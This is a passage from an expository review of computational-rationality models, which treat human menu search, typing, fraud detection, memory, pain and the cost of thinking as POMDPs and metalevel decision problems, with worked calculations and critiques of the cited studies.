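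Chen and colleagues chose large numbers to favour accuracy. Sometimes the numbers come from the rules of the experiment instead. In the credit card fraud task that Howes and colleagues describe, participants had to complete 100 correct trials as quickly as possible, so each mistake meant doing another trial. The model's penalty for a mistake was the average length of a trial, which ranged from 13 to 24 seconds depending on how the screen presented the information. This penalty is better grounded than a number the modeller chooses, but the trial lengths came from the participants, whose behaviour the model was supposed to explain. The modeller could use the model's own average trial length instead.

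In everyday tasks, people differ in how much they care about mistakes. Shi and colleagues represent this in their typing model with the reward

$$R = (1 - \mathrm{Err}^{\alpha}) - w\,t,$$

where $\mathrm{Err}$ is the error rate, $t$ is the time taken, $w$ is the price of time and $\alpha$ determines how much small error rates matter. If $\alpha$ is 1, an error rate of 1% subtracts 0.01 from the reward. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, it subtracts 0.1, which is a better description of someone who hates typos.

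A badly chosen reward can make absurd behaviour optimal. Chandramouli and colleagues give the example of a typist who presses no keys because the penalty for mistakes is too heavy. Suppose a correct press earns 1 point, a wrong press loses 20, and the finger misses once in 20 presses. Each press then loses 0.05 points on average, and the best policy is never to type.

The time penalty can have the same effect. In the groups that Shi and colleagues modelled, young adults typed about 29 words a minute and people aged 67 to 89 typed fewer than five. A sentence of 20 characters would take the young adults about 8 seconds and the older group about 51. If $w$ is 0.03 per second, time subtracts about 0.24 from the young typist's reward and 1.53 from the older typist's. Since perfect accuracy adds only 1, the simulated older typist should submit an empty message at once. A modeller who tested the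 reward only on young adults would miss this problem.

Absurd behaviour can also come from poor training, which needs a different fix. Selder and colleagues trained more than 500 policies, many of them for a task in which a simulated arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. When they rewarded only closeness to the correct button, the finger touched it from the side without pressing it. This may well be the best policy under that reward, because pressing earns nothing and a correct press brings up the next colour, whose button may be further away.

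When the reward was only for correct presses, most policies succeeded with just the green button. Pressing all four buttons would have earned more, so the training was at fault. With a bonus for correct presses and a penalty for effort, the arm did not move at all, which could be the fault of either the training or the reward. One way to find out is to calculate what a policy that does press the buttons would earn under this reward. If it would earn more than the motionless arm, the training failed. A reward that combined closeness with a bonus produced nearly perfect success. The closeness term is an example of reward shaping, which the section on reinforcement learning covers.

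Selder and colleagues also found that the balance between the terms often mattered little. Without an effort penalty, every bonus they tried between 0.5 and 100 led to correct presses every time. This makes the model easier to build, but it also means that a person's success rate is weak evidence of how much they value success.

All these rewards reflect the experimenter's view of the task. Chandramouli and colleagues note that, psychologically, rewards are always internal, and that people explore out of curiosity even without being paid. An experiment's payoff is therefore at best a proxy for what participants want.

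The worm experiment complicates this further, because it shows that an agent can do better at a goal if it is also rewarded for something else. Sorg and colleagues gave the forgetful bird a new reward that put a small weight on eating and a much larger one on actions it had not recently taken from the same place. The bird then found about 14,900 worms in 200,000 steps, compared with fewer than two when it was rewarded only for eating. It still did worse than the bird that kept track of the corridors.

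An agent with a complete belief needs no separate drive to explore, as the first section explained, but an agent with a poor memory can benefit from one. Since both agents explore, an observer who sees only their behaviour could attribute it to either a good memory or curiosity. Modellers who make the wrong assumption about people's memory may therefore attribute the wrong motives to them.

### The menu model in full

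Chen and colleagues summarise what the simulated person knows about a menu of $n$ items in $2n+1$ numbers. Each item has two numbers, one for the relevance of its meaning or first letter and one for whether it is about as long as the target. The remaining number is the position of the eyes. All of them start blank. The agent has $n+2$ actions, since it can look at any of the $n$ items, select the item it is looking at, or leave the menu because the target is probably absent.

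Each look takes 400 milliseconds, and the eye movement before it takes 37 milliseconds plus 2.7 milliseconds per degree. The person learns an item's meaning only by looking straight at it. They see its length with a probability of 0.95 when looking at it, 0.89 when looking at the item directly above or below it, and zero otherwise. Chen and colleagues chose these values for a screen with items 0.75 centimetres high, viewed from 65 centimetres away.

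They illustrate the model with a search for "Show Next Tab" in a menu of four items, where a dash marks what the person does not yet know:

| Action | Relevance of items 1 to 4 | Eyes on item | Length match of items 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | –, –, –, – | – | –, –, –, – |
| Look at item 1, "Minimize" | 0, –, –, – | 1 | 0, 0, –, – |
| Look at item 3, "Show Previous Tab" | 0, –, 0.3, – | 3 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
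| Look at item 4, "Show Next Tab" | 0, –, 0.3, 1 | 4 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Select item 4 | | | |

The agent skips the second item because "Minimize" is irrelevant and its neighbour has the wrong length. It does this without an explicit rule, because skipping has the higher expected total reward.

The number of possible descriptions grows quickly with the number of menu items. For eight items, Chen and colleagues give an upper bound of $5^8 \times 2^8 \times 8$, or 800 million. If the length entries can also be blank, as in their example, the bound is over 20 billion. Most of these combinations never occur, because real menus have structure.

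Chen and colleagues used Q-learning to find the policy. Q-learning is an RL method that keeps a running estimate of the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. The agent began by acting at random and trained on 20 million trials, each with a newly generated menu. They then ran the finished policy on 10,000 new menus.

### How experience changes the strategy

Chen and colleagues trained separate policies on alphabetical menus, on menus grouped by meaning and on unorganised menus, and tested each policy on all three types. The policies trained on alphabetical and grouped menus were each quick on the type they had learned from and slower on the others. The policy trained on unorganised menus took about the same time on every type, because the order of the items had not been useful in training. All three policies had the same simulated vision and reward, and differed only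 in the menus they were trained on.

The experience also explains where the eyes go. In grouped menus, the policy can skip a whole group after reading its first item, because it treats that item as a sample of the rest. In unorganised menus, the only clue to an unread item is its length.

Chen and colleagues then compared the model with the eye movements that Bailly and colleagues had recorded from 21 people. The laboratory menus had different statistics from the Mac menus, so Chen and colleagues retrained the model on the laboratory menus' distribution without changing its assumptions about eyesight and reward. They compared how often people and the model looked at the target when it was at each menu position. The adjusted $R^2$, which would be 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.84 for alphabetical menus, 0.65 for unorganised ones and 0.80 for grouped ones. In the grouped menus, which had four items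 per group, gazes on the target peaked at positions 1 and 5, where the groups began. In the alphabetical menus, both people and the model looked more often at targets near either end, perhaps because people can easily guess the positions of words that begin with very early or very late letters.

The model's clearest misfit was in the unorganised menus, where it predicted gazes on a target in position 1 badly. One possible reason is that the state description gives the eyes no starting position, so the model's first look can land on any item without extra penalty. The participants had just read the target's name above the menu, and their eyes entered from the top. Bailly and colleagues had to add a term to their model for gazes still resting on that name.

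The model also overstated the benefit of alphabetical order for gazes on the target. Chen and colleagues claim only that the effects on search time have the right direction, so the model does not reach the last step of the ladder. However, the simulated person, like real people, searched more slowly when they knew the meaning of the target but not the exact word. The length of unread items was then no longer a clue, and the average search time rose from 1,458 to 2,183 milliseconds.

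The earlier model by Bailly and colleagues is a set of equations for where people spend their time looking. It reached an $R^2$ of 0.90 for unorganised menus, 0.90 for alphabetical menus and 0.76 for grouped menus. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Chen and colleagues, because the earlier model had to account for many more data points, including the effects of practice. Bailly and colleagues also fitted several parameters separately to each type of menu. They would need new data from people to model a fourth type, whereas Chen and colleagues would need only a new set of training menus.

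Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) count experience as one of three sources of the bounds on behaviour, alongside mental mechanisms and subjective utility, and they treat a failed prediction as a reason to revise the theory of these bounds. A modeller who is free to choose the experience can therefore make a wrong theory of eyesight fit the data by inventing a suitable history of menus. Using the survey of Mac applications guards against this, because the menus were fixed before anyone looked at the model's behaviour.

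The comparison with people is less secure because it assumes that the participants had adapted completely to the laboratory's menus, although they had been using ordinary ones for years. A stricter test would be to train the model on the Mac menus and compare it with the participants' first few searches in the laboratory, then train it on the laboratory menus and compare it with their later searches.

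## Writing limits of perception and memory into the model

Retraining the menu model on new menus changed its experience but not its visual limits. A modeller also has to specify what people can see, do and remember. Each of these limits belongs in a particular part of a POMDP, and the choice of part matters because the computed policy works around the agent's limits.

| Limit | Where it enters | Example | How the agent can compensate |
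|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred or noisy senses | Observation function $Z$ | Text that people can read only by looking straight at it | Look closer or look again |
| Unsteady movement | Transition function $T$ | A finger that lands on the neighbouring key | Check the result |
| Time and effort | Reward function $R$ | A penalty for each glance | Stop sooner |
| A deadline | State $S$, as the time left | Thirty seconds to read a page | Accept weaker evidence near the end |
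| Poor memory | What the policy may condition on | A forgotten sighting | Look again just before acting |
| Uncertainty about one's own body | State $S$, as a hidden part | An injury that may have healed | Test the injured part |

Modellers often assume that movement is perfect. In the menu model, as Howes and colleagues note, every eye movement lands on the intended item. Adding motor error can change how people look as well as how they move. Suppose the agent in the two-door game has an unsteady hand and opens the door it didn't intend to one time in five, with the rest of the game unchanged. Waiting for a lead of two is now worth 6.18 points and waiting for a lead of one is worth 6.30, so the agent should look less than it did with a steady hand. An observer might attribute the shorter search to impatience, but the agent looks less because careful looking is worth less when it often fails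 to carry out its decision.

If the agent faces a deadline, the modeller has to include the time left in the state, because the best action depends on it. With only a penalty for time, the agent can take as many glances as it likes, so the lead at which it should open a door never changes. But if one door is ahead by one and only one glance remains, the agent should open that door at once, because a single further glance is not worth its time penalty, as the earlier calculation showed. With the same lead and unlimited glances, it should look again.

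*A Resource-Rational Principle for Modeling Visual Attention Control* (Bai, 2026) combines several of these limits in a model of reading. The simulated reader sees only the letters near the point of fixation, forgets, and has 30, 60 or 90 seconds to read a text. It holds separate beliefs about words, sentences and the whole text, supported by a store of known words, a short-term memory and a long-term memory for the gist. With less time, both the model and human readers read faster, skipped more words, went back less often and understood less. When Bai adjusts its eyesight, memory and sensitivity to costs, the model can also match the range of differences between readers. Because so many limits are adjustable, a good match is only weak evidence that each one is right.

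### Nine cues and four displays

The credit card fraud model that Howes and colleagues describe depends mostly on its observation function. Nine cues about a transaction, such as its amount, appeared in a three-by-three grid, and each indicated either fraud or a normal transaction. A cue's validity is the probability that it indicates fraud when the transaction is fraudulent. The best cue had a validity of 0.85, the next two had 0.70 and 0.65, three had 0.60, and the last three had 0.55. Participants had to learn from experience which cues were worth using.

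The state is the pattern of nine cues, which gives $2^9$ or 512 states. The agent has 11 actions: it can look at any of the nine cues, block the transaction or allow it. Looking doesn't change the pattern, so the transition function leaves the state unchanged. An observation marks each cue as fraud, normal or unknown, so there are at most $3^9$ or 19,683 observations. The reward subtracts the time each look takes and the penalty already described for mistakes.

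The four displays differed in two ways. They showed the cues as text or as blocks of colour, either from the start or only after a click. The model can read text only at the point of fixation. It can also see colour in the periphery, with a probability that depends on the size of the block and on its distance $e$ from the point of fixation, both in degrees of visual angle:

$$\Pr(\text{colour visible}) = \Pr\left(X > 0.035e^2 + 0.1e + 0.1\right)$$

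Here $X$ is a random value centred on the block's size, with a standard deviation of 0.7 times that size. (The formula printed by Howes and colleagues adds the size twice, but this version adds it once.) A block 2 degrees wide is visible 91% of the time when the eyes are on it, 65% at a distance of 5 degrees and 3% at 10 degrees.

Howes and colleagues set the time for each look from the participants' own gazes, which averaged 0.66 seconds per cue, and computed a policy for each participant. The predicted number of cues looked at was 6.2 for visible text, 4.0 for covered text, 3.8 for covered colour and 3.1 for visible colour. Participants also looked at the most cues when the text was visible. Visible colour needs so few looks because, under the same observation function, a person can pick up several cues from one place. In simulations, the agent often looked at a poor cue surrounded by good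 ones, much as people's eyes tend to land on dull spots between interesting ones.

Starke and Baber (2018), in *The effect of four user interface concepts on visual scan pattern similarity*, had 32 people judge 100 transactions, with eight people using each of four displays. Visible text led to the most complete search and visible colour led to the fastest decisions, but accuracy did not differ significantly between displays. People repeated short sequences of looks but did not repeat their whole scan patterns.

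The model explains the differences between displays better than it explains the number of cues. Suppose half of the transactions are fraudulent, the cues err independently, and each cue is equally accurate for normal and fraudulent transactions. An agent that uses only the best cue is then right 85% of the time. The next two cues cannot change its decision even if both disagree, because the best cue gives odds of 5.67 to 1 and the other two together give only 4.33 to 1. Using all nine cues raises accuracy to 86.5%. Starke and Baber likewise calculated that complex strategies could achieve little more than simple ones. If a mistake subtracts 20 seconds, the extra 1.5 percentage points save 0.3 seconds on average, less than the time for one more look. With visible text, the agent should therefore look at one cue and decide.

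Either the cues did not fit these assumptions, or the learning algorithm found a policy that was far from the best one. Participants had another reason to look at many cues, since they did not know at first which ones were good. The model had already learned this from simulated practice, so its agreement with people about looking at six cues may be partly a coincidence.

The fraud model represents the past by keeping a probability for each of the 512 patterns and updating them all by Bayes' rule, whereas the menu model keeps only its partly blank list. In the fraud task, the agent sees each cue either correctly or not at all, so a list of the cues it has seen determines all 512 probabilities. A policy that used this list could therefore do equally well.

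A simple list limits what the agent can infer when observations can be wrong. If the agent in the two-door game remembered only its latest glance, it would record "left" both after two "left" glances and after a "right" followed by a "left", although the correct beliefs are 0.941 and 0.5 respectively. A modeller who uses a full belief assumes that people can weigh everything they have seen. If they use a cruder summary instead, they assume that people forget in a particular way, and the policy will be the best one for an agent that forgets in that way.

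### An exact belief from a faulty record

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, describe forgetting more generally. Their agent keeps a record of everything it has seen and done, but the record can change after the event. If $\tilde h_t$ is the remembered history at step $t$, then

$$\tilde h_t = f_\theta(a_{t-1}, o_t, \tilde h_{t-1}, \varepsilon_t).$$

The function $f_\theta$ takes the latest action, the new observation, the previous record and a random draw $\varepsilon_t$, and returns a new record. It may lose or alter any entry, however old. The parameter $\theta$ describes how bad the person's memory is. From the faulty record, the agent computes an exact belief,

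$$\tilde b_t(s_t) \propto \sum_{s_0,\dots,s_{t-1}} b_0(s_0)\prod_{i=1}^{t} T(s_{i-1},\tilde a_{i-1},s_i)\,Z(s_i,\tilde a_{i-1},\tilde o_i),$$

where $b_0$ is the starting belief and the tildes mark actions and observations as the agent now remembers them. The sum covers every way the world could have reached its present state, and weights each by how well it fits the record. The agent then follows the best policy for beliefs of this kind, with some randomness, so that it usually but not always takes the better action.

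Unlike the belief in the first section, this one cannot be updated from its previous value and the latest observation alone, because memories can change. Suppose the agent in the two-door game has seen "left" twice, so that its belief in the left door is 0.941, and then forgets one of the glances. The remaining entry supports a belief of only 0.8. The ordinary update cannot make this correction, because the old belief combines both glances and keeps no separate trace of the forgotten one. If the next glance gives "right", the ordinary update returns 0.8, while the record, now one "left" and one "right", supports 0.5. The agent therefore has to recompute its belief from the whole record at every step, and the work grows with the record's length.

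The model is still a POMDP. If the modeller treats the contents of memory as part of the state, the world and the memory together change from step to step in the usual way. The agent loses only the ability to update its belief about the world from its previous belief.

The equation computes the agent's belief as if each remembered observation were real, without accounting for the possibility that memory has altered it. The policy can partly compensate, because the agent learned it while practising with the same bad memory. People sometimes go further and doubt a memory as they recall it.

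Zhu and colleagues tested the model in a T-shaped maze. The agent starts in the hallway and sees only the nine squares around it. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm at the top holds the goal. The reward for reaching the correct arm shrinks as the agent takes more steps. At each step, every remembered sighting of the object turns into a default value with probability $\theta$. An agent with $\theta = 0$ went down one step, saw the object and walked straight to the correct arm. At 0.4, it stayed near the object to collect more sightings. At 0.7, it forgot the object before the turn and went back to check. At 1, it ignored the room and guessed.

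The two forgetful agents probably behave differently because repeated sightings help one much more than the other. Suppose the latest sighting has been through two rounds of forgetting by the time the agent reaches the turn. With $\theta = 0.4$, that sighting survives with probability 0.36, and sightings on the two previous steps raise the chance that at least one survives to 0.56. With $\theta = 0.7$, the two earlier sightings raise the chance only from 0.09 to 0.12. Staying longer hardly helps an agent that forgets so fast, so it does better to go back once it notices that it has forgotten.

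These behaviours look human, but Zhu and colleagues did not compare them with human data, and they acknowledge that the memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents. The agent also knows exactly how the maze works, so all its errors come from forgetting. $\theta$ is mainly useful as a quantity that an assistant could infer from a person's behaviour, which a later section covers.

### Searching more items than memory can hold

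People can search a crowded screen without returning much to places they have already checked, even though visual short-term memory is limited. Sourulahti, Janssen and Jokinen (2024), in *Modeling Rational Adaptation of Visual Search to Hierarchical Structures*, cite evidence that people can avoid only four or five such places at a time. They propose that people remember groups, so someone who has finished a block of items needs to remember only the block. Sourulahti and Jokinen (2026), in *Modeling Adaptive Visual Search in Semantically Hierarchical Layouts*, add word meanings, so that reading "bus" can rule out a whole list when the target is "July".

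The agent remembers the last six items it has read and drops the oldest when a new one arrives. A second level of memory marks whole groups as irrelevant or worth searching. At each step, the policy receives the contents of both levels, the position of the eyes, the distance to every item and each item's group, but not the rest of the history. The agent can return to an item, but returning takes time, so it learns to avoid doing so.

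Remembering the last six items would not be enough on its own for efficient search. An agent that avoided those items and otherwise chose at random would need about 42 fixations on average to find one word among 48, compared with 24.5 for an agent that never returned to a word. With words in no meaningful order, the simulated searcher needed 24.1, while a comparison model with unlimited memory, which always moved to the nearest unread word, needed 23.6.

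Sourulahti and Jokinen gave similar searches to 60 people, with 16, 24 or 48 words arranged in lists of four. After the modellers added 125 milliseconds to the preparation of each eye movement and set how reliably the agent stores categories, the predicted search times correlated with people's with an $R^2$ of 0.94. In the largest layouts, people took 4.0 seconds when the lists had no theme and 2.7 seconds when each list had its own theme. The model predicted 4.1 and 3.3 seconds, so it underestimated how much the themes helped people. Sourulahti and Jokinen suspect that people use further levels of grouping that the model lacks.

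The experiment gives only weak support for the limit of six items. The comparison model with unlimited memory also took 4.0 seconds to search 48 unorganised words, the same as people. Both models were somewhat too fast on smaller layouts. The limit is also looser than it sounds, because the agent keeps marked groups until the search ends and could hold all 12 lists in the largest layout. Even without any memory, it could avoid returning to words by following a fixed path around the screen, since the position of its eyes would determine where it looks next.

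Sourulahti and Jokinen also compared the model with eye movements that other researchers had recorded from people searching menus of 36 words. The model made more fixations than people did. The comparison model with perfect memory also made more fixations than people when the words were in random order, so better memory could not have removed the difference. The likelier cause is the observation function, which lets the agent take in only one word per fixation, while people can sometimes take in several.

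### An injury as the hidden state

In all these models, the hidden state lies in the outside world, but it can also lie in the agent's own body. Someone with a sore back has to decide whether to carry the shopping without knowing for certain whether the back has healed. *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* divides much of the earlier modelling of pain into models that infer the state of the body without choosing actions and models that choose actions but assume the state is known. In *Homeostasis after injury*, Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour (2026) combine inference and action in a small POMDP.

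The body is either injured or healthy, and it stays that way throughout an episode. The agent has four actions:

| Action | Reward if injured | Reward if healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Do something demanding | −400 | 100 |
| Rest | 100 | −100 |
| Probe the injury | −4 | 0 |
| Do nothing | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Demanding activity and rest end the episode, while the other two actions let the agent gather evidence first. Probing might mean putting weight on a recently broken leg. The task resembles the tiger problem, except that the penalty for gathering evidence depends on the hidden state.

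In the model, prodding a sore spot can be worthwhile even though it hurts. An agent that thinks injury and health equally likely loses 150 points on average by being active and averages zero by resting. If it knew its true state, it would earn 100 points whether injured or healthy. Certainty would raise its average score by 100 points, and each probe subtracts only 2 on average, so the agent probes repeatedly until it is sure enough to choose.

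Mahajan and colleagues model tonic pain, the lasting ache after an injury, as proportional to the agent's belief that it is injured. They model phasic pain, the brief hurt from a probe, as proportional to the penalty the agent expects from the probe. Pain in this model therefore depends partly on inference, and it can continue after the body has healed.

To show how, they simulated an agent that had recovered from an injury but was still unsure whether it had healed. When the penalty for probing an injured body was 4 points, the agent probed, its belief in the injury fell, and it became active again. When the penalty was 16 points, the agent preferred to do nothing, so its belief hardly changed, its tonic pain persisted and it rested more often. Probing would have carried no penalty because the body was healthy, but the agent could not know that without probing. This fits the clinical idea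 that fear of movement prolongs back pain, and adds that, in the model, avoidance takes over when the penalty for probing an injured body is large enough.

That condition depends on the penalty for doing nothing. The average probe reading differs by 15 units between injured and healthy bodies, and the readings have a standard deviation of 15. When the agent does nothing, the averages differ by 5 units and the standard deviation is 30. One probe therefore gives as much evidence as 36 steps of doing nothing. At half a point per step, those steps would subtract 18 points, while a probe would subtract at most 16. Mahajan and colleagues say that doing nothing has no penalty in this simulation, but their list of rewards includes one, and the agent seems to prefer doing nothing only if the penalty is close to zero.

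The simulations also leave out healing, as Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge, and this matters for the explanation of chronic pain. If an injury has a 5% chance of healing each day, an agent that begins 90% sure that it is injured and gets no new evidence for 30 days should then be only 19% sure. With these rewards, activity is better than rest once the belief drops below 29%, so an agent that understood healing would eventually become active even if it never tested its back. For avoidance to sustain the pain, the person must also underestimate how quickly injuries heal.

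The other cause of lasting pain in the model is a wrong starting belief, even though the agent reasons correctly from it. A healthy agent that starts out almost certain that it is injured takes longer to find out that it has recovered. An injured agent that starts out almost certain that it is healthy probes more, and so suffers more phasic pain before it discovers the injury.

Mahajan and colleagues did not fit the model to any data, and they describe their choice of rewards as rather arbitrary. *Neural Associative Skill Memories for safer robotics and modelling human sensorimotor repertoires* makes a related criticism, that such models typically rely on a hand-written account of how the body produces its signals. The link between tonic pain and belief can also be tested. If actions that bring information relieve tonic pain as well as sharp pain, Mahajan and colleagues would instead tie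 tonic pain to the value of the belief, which is the total reward the agent expects from then on.

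## Counting the cost of thinking

The limits described so far affect what an agent can see, remember and do, but not how well it reasons. In the two-door game, each glance counts against the agent's score, but the work of deciding how long to keep glancing does not. An agent that thinks only one step ahead opens a door at a lead of one and averages 7.5 points, compared with 7.94 for an agent that plans fully. If full planning took a person more effort than the extra 0.44 points were worth, they would do better to think only one step ahead, but a standard POMDP has no term for that effort.

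Limited information and limited computation are easy to confuse because both lead to hesitation and mistakes. Someone choosing between a 70% chance of $21 and a 35% chance of $40 has all the relevant information, but may not know which offer is better until they multiply and find that the first is worth $14.70 on average and the second $14. This is a problem for the theory because an ideal Bayesian agent already knows the product of any two numbers it can see, so it learns nothing by thinking. A model in which thinking matters has to weaken that ideal somewhere.

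### Mental steps as actions

One way to account for the effort of thinking is to hide the facts from the controller, even when they are in plain view, and let it learn about them only through mental steps. *Apparently Irrational Choice as Optimal Sequential Decision Making* (Chen, Chang and Howes, 2021) does this for choices among three gambles, each with a probability of winning and an amount to win. The controller has 12 actions. Six compare two of the gambles on either probability or amount, three calculate the average payoff of one gamble, and three choose a gamble. Choosing the gamble with the highest average payoff earns 1 point, and any other choice loses 1. Each mental step subtracts a small amount $c$, so a step is worth taking only if it raises the chance of a correct choice by more than $c/2$.

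Mental steps can also go wrong. A comparison gives a random answer with some fixed probability, and a calculation returns

$$E = p^{\alpha} v + \varepsilon,$$

where $p$ is the probability, $v$ is the amount, $\varepsilon$ is a random error and $\alpha$ allows for people who treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. The agent keeps a list of its results, which starts blank like the list in the menu model. An RL algorithm found the policy from 3 million training samples.

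Chen, Chang and Howes trained one agent that could only compare, one that could only calculate and one that could do both. When comparisons and calculations were free of error, all three agents came close to the best possible average payoff. Errors made all of them worse, but the agent that could do both did best at every level of error. Comparisons are therefore useful because they provide separate evidence when calculations are unreliable.

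They may also explain the attraction effect, a well-known oddity in human choice. Suppose people choose between two gambles with the same average payoff, a target with the larger amount and a competitor with the higher probability. Adding a decoy that is worse than the target in both respects, but not worse than the competitor in both, makes people choose the target more often. The decoy should not affect the choice between the other two, since nobody should want it.

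The decoy gives useful information to an agent that is unsure of its own calculations. If three gambles are drawn at random and the agent knows only that the target beats the decoy, the target is the best of the three with probability two thirds and the competitor with probability one third, so the agent should pick the target. This inference is unfounded in the laboratory, where experimenters do not draw gambles at random and deliberately make the target and the competitor equal in value. Because they are equal, though, picking the target does no harm.

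The agent reproduced the results of Wedell's 1991 experiment with four sets of gambles. In three sets, both people and the agent chose the target more often than the competitor. In the fourth, a control, the decoy favoured neither gamble and the effect disappeared for both. With a single policy and one set of parameters, the agent also matched the pattern in Trueblood's 2012 experiment, in which people judged which of three suspects had most likely committed a crime. People in that experiment also preferred an option that lay between the other two (the compromise effect) and were less likely to choose an option when the set contained a very similar one (the similarity effect).

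Chen, Chang and Howes adjusted the parameters until these patterns appeared, and they claim only that the human pattern is one the agent can produce. As the parameters vary, the target's advantage over the competitor ranges from 0 to more than 43 percentage points. For people, it was 14 points in one experiment and 17 in the other. The fitted calculation error was eight times as large for the suspects as for the gambles, although the human effects were nearly the same size. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about how badly people calculate.

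The model also predicts that the attraction effect grows when calculations become less accurate, and shrinks when comparisons become less accurate or the penalty for each mental step increases. People show weaker context effects under time pressure. This fits the model if time pressure mainly makes comparisons less accurate or increases the penalty for each step, but if it mainly makes calculations less accurate, the effect should get stronger.

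The model predicts people's choices better than it predicts the steps they take to reach them. The agent nearly always began by calculating. With random gambles it usually made its choice by the fourth step, but with the attraction sets it used the fourth step to compare two amounts 92% of the time. Chen, Chang and Howes acknowledge that this order conflicts with theories in which people prefer comparison to calculation. They also cite eye-tracking evidence that people switch between options more often than they look at everything about one option, which supports those theories.

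### Deciding what to think about

A metalevel MDP makes computation the whole subject of the decision process. The idea goes back to 1968, when, according to Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, Matheson and I. J. Good each proposed choosing computations by how much they should improve the final decision. In the definition given by Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, the states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are computations, plus one action, written $\bot$, that stops thinking and acts. The rewards are

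$$r(b,c) = -\lambda, \qquad r(b,\bot) = \max_a \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\big[U(s,a)\big],$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of a computation and $U$ is the utility of taking action $a$ when the true state is $s$. The value of a computation is the improvement in the decision that the agent can expect if it performs the computation and then continues in the best way, minus the price of all the computations involved. The agent stops when no computation has a positive value.

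This is the belief form of a POMDP in which the hidden facts never change and every action except the last only gathers information. The two-door game fits this description exactly if each glance stands for a thought. At a lead of one, another glance has a value of 8.44 − 8, or 0.44 points.

Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a computation. For the doors, this limit is 5/0.5, or 10 glances, and the best policy averages 2.94. A single game can exceed the limit. In about one game in 90,000, the two glances disagree in each of the first ten pairs. The agent has then lost as many points as the prize is worth, but the best policy is still to look again.

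They also show that an option of known value can change which of the other options the agent should examine first. Option 1 is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, option 2 is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, and examining either one to learn its true value subtracts 0.2 from the payoff. If a third option is worth 0, the agent should start with option 1, which yields 1.05 on average compared with 1.01 for starting with option 2. If the third option is worth 1, the agent should start with option 2, which yields 1.20 compared with 1.14. The order changes because the agent can fall back on the third option when option 2 turns out badly.

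Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, used a metalevel MDP to derive strategies that psychologists had found by observation and luck. In their experiment, 2,368 people each made 20 choices among six gambles. A table on the screen had a column for each gamble and a row for each of four possible outcomes. Participants knew how likely each outcome was, but had to click a cell to see what a gamble would pay in that outcome. The 50 conditions varied the price of a click from 0 to 8 points, the spread of the payoffs and how unequal the probabilities were.

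A simplified case shows how rules of thumb emerge from this model. Suppose one outcome has a probability of 0.85, the other three have 0.05 each, and payoffs average 0 with a standard deviation of 75. Before any clicks, seeing one gamble's payoff for the likely outcome improves the choice by about 25 points on average, compared with 1.5 points for an unlikely outcome. An agent that looks only at the likely outcome should stop once it finds a payoff above some threshold. If a click costs 8 points, the threshold is about 58 and the agent will open all six payoffs for that outcome 29% of the time. If a click costs 1 point, the threshold is about 132 and it will open all six 82% of the time.

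Psychologists call the behaviour at the lower price take-the-best, which means choosing by the most important attribute alone. The computed strategies included take-the-best, the laborious method of weighing everything, and two strategies that earlier research had missed. One stops at the first good payoff in the most likely outcome, and the other goes on to check the most promising gambles in the next most likely outcome.

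People used all four strategies and mostly switched between them as the model did. They weighed everything only when clicks were free, and relied more on take-the-best when one outcome was much likelier than the rest. But they made 3.8 fewer clicks per choice than the model and earned only 57.1% as many points. Krueger and colleagues attribute 63% of the shortfall to using the wrong strategy for the problem, and more than half of that to choices made without any clicks. Another 23% could reflect unmeasured burdens, such as the effort of clicking, if people responded to them optimally.

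The clicks stand in for thoughts, but they reveal information that was hidden on the screen. The model adds up the payoffs perfectly, with no penalty for the effort. That simplification may not matter much in this task, since failures to use the revealed payoffs well explain only 6.8% of the shortfall. It would matter more if all 24 payoffs were visible from the start.

### Looking a limited distance ahead

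People may also reduce computation by planning only a few steps ahead. In *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* (Snider, Lee and colleagues, 2015), participants moved up a scrolling grid of discs by touching one of the two discs above the last one, and larger discs scored more. The researchers compared participants with simulated planners that varied in how many rows they looked ahead and how often they replanned. When the grid moved slowly, people behaved like planners that looked four rows ahead and replanned at every step, or like planners that looked five rows ahead and replanned every three or four steps.

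This trade-off looks like a fixed budget for adding up scores. If a planner scores every path separately, it needs

$$W = \frac{(d+1)\,2^{d}}{r}$$

operations per step. The human trade-off followed a line of about 48 operations on the slow grid and 12 on the fast one. For example, looking five rows ahead and replanning every fourth step takes 6 × 32/4 = 48. A more efficient method that reuses partial sums predicted the wrong trade-off. Snider and colleagues think that deliberate addition at this speed is impossible and suggest that the visual system does the work. There were only six participants, two of them authors of the study, so the exact budgets deserve little weight.

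A limited computation budget explains some errors that random noise cannot. The standard model of imperfect choice makes the probability of an action proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's value and a smaller $\beta$ means noisier choices. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes someone who prefers an orange star to a blue one and usually walks to the orange star. When the route to the orange star is just as short but harder to find, the person settles for the blue one. The values are the same in both cases, so the noise model predicts the same choice probabilities.

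Jacob and colleagues instead assume that the person runs a search algorithm and stops after $n$ steps, where $n$ varies from one decision to the next:

$$\Pr(a \mid s) = \sum_{n} \Pr(n)\,\pi_n(a \mid s).$$

Here $\pi_n$ is what the algorithm would do if it stopped after $n$ steps. One long run produces all the shorter ones, so the sum takes little more computation than its last term. In mazes with simulated walkers, the budget model predicted 44% of moves and the noise model 20%, but the walkers had been simulated with the budget model. In human chess games, its advantage over a rival model was much smaller, at 44.2% to 43.8%. The more interesting chess result is that budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in slower games.

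Some modellers represent short-sightedness with the discount factor. *Cognitive maps are generative programs* (Kryven, Curtis and colleagues, 2025) describes the search for a hidden exit in a maze as a POMDP and treats a discount factor below 1 as a limited planning horizon. With a factor of 0.9, an exit 20 steps away is worth only 12% as much as one within reach, so the agent prefers to search nearby. However, the solver still evaluates the distant future before discounting it, so this copies the effect of shallow planning without saving any computation. The paper's equation also has no penalty for steps, which makes the discount the agent's only reason to hurry, so one number has to represent both impatience and short-sightedness.

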